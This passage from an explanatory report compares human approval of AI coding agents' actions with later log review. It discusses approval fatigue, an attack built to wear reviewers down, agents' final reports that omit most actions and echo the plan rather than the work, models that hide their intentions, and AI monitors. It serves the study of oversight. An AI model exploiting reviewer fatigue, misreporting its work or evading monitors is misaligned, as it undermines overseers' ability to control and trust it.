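| What it can prevent | The action itself | Whatever harm is still to come |
| Worst case | The person approves a disastrous action | The agent does all the harm it can before anyone notices |
| Delay to the work | The number of approvals times the wait for each | None |
| Attention it needs | Many short decisions, at moments the agent chooses | Long reading, at a time the reviewer chooses |

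### Thirty minutes of delay or 200 minutes of waiting

The detection delay is the time from a harmful action until somebody stops the agent. It includes the time for the record to reach a reviewer, for the reviewer to understand it, and for the agent to stop. Carlucci and colleagues found a delay of about 30 minutes in AI companies' documents. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions in 30 minutes, so the worst case is the most harm it could do with 360 actions.

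A shorter delay helps when harm builds up over time, but not when a single action can't be undone. If a faulty page exposes ten customers' reset codes a minute, it exposes 300 customers' codes during a 30-minute delay and ten during a one-minute delay.

Approval has a different drawback, which is delay. Twenty approvals with a ten-minute wait for each add 200 minutes to a one-hour run, so the work takes four hours and 20 minutes. If each decision takes 30 seconds, the developer spends only ten minutes deciding. For the other 190 minutes, the agent is waiting for the developer to notice a request or get out of a meeting, so reading faster would barely help. A single request that arrives at 6 pm and gets an answer at 9 am delays the work by 15 hours. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives this as a drawback of the product's old default, under which developers could not start a large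 task and walk away.

Waiting for approval can take far longer than the work itself. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by coding agents inside OpenAI. The agents took 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. If each action took five seconds, all 10,000 would take about 14 hours. Waiting ten minutes for each of the 720 approvals would add 120 hours.

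Suppose approvers catch a share a of harmful actions and log readers catch a share b. Let s be the share of the harm that somebody can still prevent or undo when the log reader gets to it. Approval then prevents a of the harm, and log review prevents b × s. Even a careless approver does better than a perfect log reader if s is zero, because nobody can undo anything by the time the log is read. If everything can still be undone, s is one, and whoever catches more harmful actions prevents more harm.

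In between, the better check depends on the catch rates. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study found and fixed 39% of silent defects. With those rates, later review prevents more harm whenever s is above 0.35. That threshold is only an illustration because the two experiments tested very different tasks, but a late check can still prevent more harm than a prompt one if people catch a much larger share of problems with it.

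### Why a 97% acceptance rate proves little

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users were approving by reflex. Approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many routine actions pay less attention, would produce a rate like that, but careful reviewers would also approve nearly every prompt if the agent behaved well.

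If ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous, an attentive developer might refuse those ten and 20 harmless ones that aren't needed, while an inattentive developer might refuse 30 at random. The inattentive developer would have about a 74% chance of approving all ten dangerous requests, yet both would have the same acceptance rate, 97%. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99% of the requests that Trębacz and colleagues describe (713 of 720).

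People may also have good reasons for checking some requests less. Participants interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. No single behaviour reliably distinguished good oversight from bad. But some participants had reduced their checking without noticing at the time, so asking people whether they are paying attention isn't a reliable test either.

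Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented and 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests they read some of what they approve. The gap doesn't measure how much more carefully they read plans, because people often reject a plan to change what they asked for, while a request to run the tests gives them little to disagree with.

### What happens when a request is dangerous

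Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because each tester saw one plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach the 50th, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

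The 17% is at least as worrying as the fall to 5%. Most testers, who had no code of their own to lose, missed the danger before they had much time to get tired, so asking for their approval less often would probably not have been enough.

Part of the trouble may be that prompts don't show users enough about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had allowed actions to go ahead without a prompt. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Because the paper covers only reported problems, it doesn't show how often approval works.

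Another problem with approval, as the 80 cases suggest, is that people who dislike waiting can switch it off. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had bypassed checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of the agent with its checks turned off. If users change their settings in these ways, a company that counts on 20 approvals an hour may get none.

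An attacker could also wear a reviewer down on purpose. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. The attacker places one malicious action after a series of harmless ones. If the guard refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the guard refers only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions.

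The fatigue curve is an assumption, but the threat is plausible. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to give reviewers harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that human approval is a weaker safeguard than an automatic check, but the two groups of users may have been doing different work. Auto mode's percentage would also be lower if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode. The comparison doesn't include anyone who read logs instead.

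### How much a log reader understands

Log readers can choose a quiet time and see each action in context, so they should judge better than someone interrupted during other work. But the logs can be very long. In 100 real coding sessions used in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, the record up to the point where the user objected averaged about 54,000 tokens (roughly 40,000 words), which would take almost three hours to read. The longest would take about 17 hours. Mitchell and colleagues add that the relevant details are scattered across the agent's reasoning, its tools and its exchanges with other parts of the system, some of which can change or disappear.

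People miss things even in short records. In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. They could edit its plans, watch it work and read a written trace of each step. Of 31 attempts at three everyday tasks, 16 still ended with a wrong result. Ten of the 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save on aquarium passes were wrong.

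One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's trace recorded three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In a later study in the same work, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A flowchart of the agent's steps was the least effective of three designs for finding errors. Someone who checks a log for a sensible method may therefore be reassured even if the agent carried out that method badly.

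The shopping cart also shows why it matters who writes the record. The software around an agent logs each tool call as it happens, while the agent writes its own account of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the two in 5,851 coding sessions. The agent's final report mentioned about one action in 11. An AI reader that saw only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even when it had to name only the type of each action.

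A short report isn't necessarily a bad one, since developers don't need to hear about every file the agent opened. The method also matched each statement to at most one action, so "all tests pass" counted as covering one test run even if the agent had run the tests ten times. But the reports were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction, so a developer can't use an incomplete report as a warning sign. The further the agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work, which is a problem for a developer who has approved a plan and wants to know whether the agent followed it.

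In the account system job, a report that covered one in 11 actions would include about 270 of the 3,000 tool calls. If irreversible actions were no more likely to appear than others, it would include about two of the 24. They are probably more likely to appear because they tend to be important, but the developer could easily list all 24 from the software's log instead of relying on the agent to report them.

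When an agent's reasoning is visible, it might explain why the agent took an action, but the UK AI Security Institute has found that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable record.

### Linking findings to the record

If people can't read the whole log, an AI monitor could pick out the parts they need. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, published in October 2026, describes a test of eight AI models in this role. The researchers wanted monitors to find decisions that a user ought to verify, and to cite the evidence for each. They prepared three sets of 100 cases:

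- In the first set, they deleted several requirements from the description of a software project. The monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the description no longer explained.
- In the second, they made five changes to each project that contradicted its description but still passed the existing tests. One such change would be to mark an answer as correct when it is merely similar to the right one.
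- The third set came from real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor saw only the record before the objection.

Each monitor worked once from the original material and once from a version organised by a program that uses no AI model. For a coding session, the program splits the record into pieces, each a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call with its result. It then groups the pieces by what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent said about it. Every piece links to its place in the original record, so a person who doubts a finding can check it there.

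On the real sessions, all eight monitors cited a correct piece of evidence more often when given the organised version. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 48% of cases to 60%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 55% to 61%. No monitor scored higher than 61%, so even the best ones cited the wrong evidence in about four cases out of ten. The researchers ran them with reasoning turned off or set low, and they might do better with more reasoning.

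Long records were harder for the monitors too. On average, three of the models cited correct evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. With the organised version, the average for the longest third rose to 53%.

False alarms also use up reviewers' attention. In a separate test, half of the cases contained nothing that a user needed to check. With the organised record of real sessions, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the cases that deserved it and 16% of those that didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, which is hardly better than flagging everything. Suppose one session in 20 contains a decision the user should verify. Out of 1,000 sessions, GLM-5.3 would correctly flag 27 and wrongly flag 152, so about 15% of its alerts would be worth reading. That is better than reading all 1,000, but a reviewer who finds nothing in five out of six alerts could soon become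 as careless as one who approves too many prompts.

The researchers also built the method into OpenAI's Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on known failures, running each task once with the reviews and once without. Codex told the user about the main problem in all five runs with the reviews and in none of the runs without them. In one task, the agent's checks of an online service had passed because they reused saved responses, and the review led Codex to report that nobody had tested a live connection. These five chosen cases demonstrate the method but don't show how often it works.

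All the reviewers in these tests were AI models. Links to the evidence should help people verify findings faster, but it is still unknown whether people would judge the agent's decisions more accurately, and better displays have fallen short of expectations before.

A monitor like this could help approvers as well as log readers. An approval request for the database conversion could link to the trial run and the instruction the agent relied on, so the developer would see more than the command itself.

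### Combining approval and review

Approval protects best against actions nobody can undo, and log review takes the least effort for everything else, so most sensible designs use both. Each action's risk grade determines how it is checked, though approval and log review are not the only options.

| Design | Actions it suits | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Serious and irreversible ones | Converting the live customer database | The agent waits every time |
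| Batched approvals | Ones the agent can prepare and hold | Twenty replies to customers | A bad item may hide among good ones |
| Delayed execution with a right of veto | Ones that can safely happen later | Deleting old accounts | Silence may mean that nobody looked |
| Live monitoring with a stop button | Ones whose harm builds up gradually | Moving customers to the new system in groups | Some harm happens before anyone reacts |
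| Sampled audits | Frequent, minor and reversible ones | Edits to a separate copy of the code | Rare disasters slip through |

**Batched approvals** reduce the total wait. If the 20 requests in the one-hour run arrive in four groups of five, and each group still waits ten minutes, the delay falls from 200 minutes to 40. This works only if the agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. For example, it can write 20 replies before sending any, but it can't start converting a database without permission. People don't seem to mind being interrupted at well-chosen points. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 81% of participants preferred checks along the way to a single check at the end.

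**Delayed execution** gives the developer much longer to object than a 30-second notice does. For example, the agent might mark old accounts for deletion but keep them recoverable for 30 days. The delay has to be longer than any likely absence, since a 24-hour delay that starts on Friday evening will end before most people are back at work. If a mistake would be disastrous, the agent shouldn't treat silence as consent, however long the delay.

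Live monitoring might shorten the detection delay from half an hour to two minutes, so that the agent takes 24 actions before detection instead of 360. But stopping an agent can also do damage. If it halts halfway through a database conversion, it may leave some customers in the old system and some in the new one. It is safer to divide such work into groups that can each be finished or reversed separately.

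**Sampled audits** take the least attention and mainly find common mistakes. If the developer checks a random 150 of the agent's 3,000 actions, and 2% of the 3,000 are faulty, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty action. Like a random sample of code, though, the audit would probably miss a single disastrous mistake.

Companies already combine several of these methods. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's Bedrock Agents let a person confirm a proposed action, or take over and change its details, before it runs. OpenAI lets its own developers' agents move quickly on low-risk actions, makes higher-risk ones explicit, and keeps records that explain what the agents did.

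OpenAI's automatic reviewer shows how much waiting such a combination can save. Of the 720 requests that would have interrupted somebody, it refused seven. The agent then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. If each wait lasts ten minutes, the total falls from 120 hours to half an hour.

The saving carries some risk. In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, the reviewer let through about 10% of the actions in which an agent had gone too far. It also never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues say it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. A person or another monitor therefore still has to read the logs.

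A system that relies on asking a person also needs a rule for when no one is there. Claude Code's auto mode normally stops and asks the user after repeated refusals. When it runs unattended, as in an overnight script, it ends the process instead. This wastes some work, but it stops the agent from continuing to look for a way around the refusals.

Even if no one reacts faster, the developer can also reduce the harm a fault can do by releasing changes to a few customers first. Suppose the account system has 10,000 customers, and a fault in the new login page would expose all of them within half an hour. If the developer releases the page to 1% of customers and watches it for an hour, the fault exposes at most 100 people. This delays the launch by an hour, which is less than the 70 minutes spent waiting for seven ten-minute approvals.
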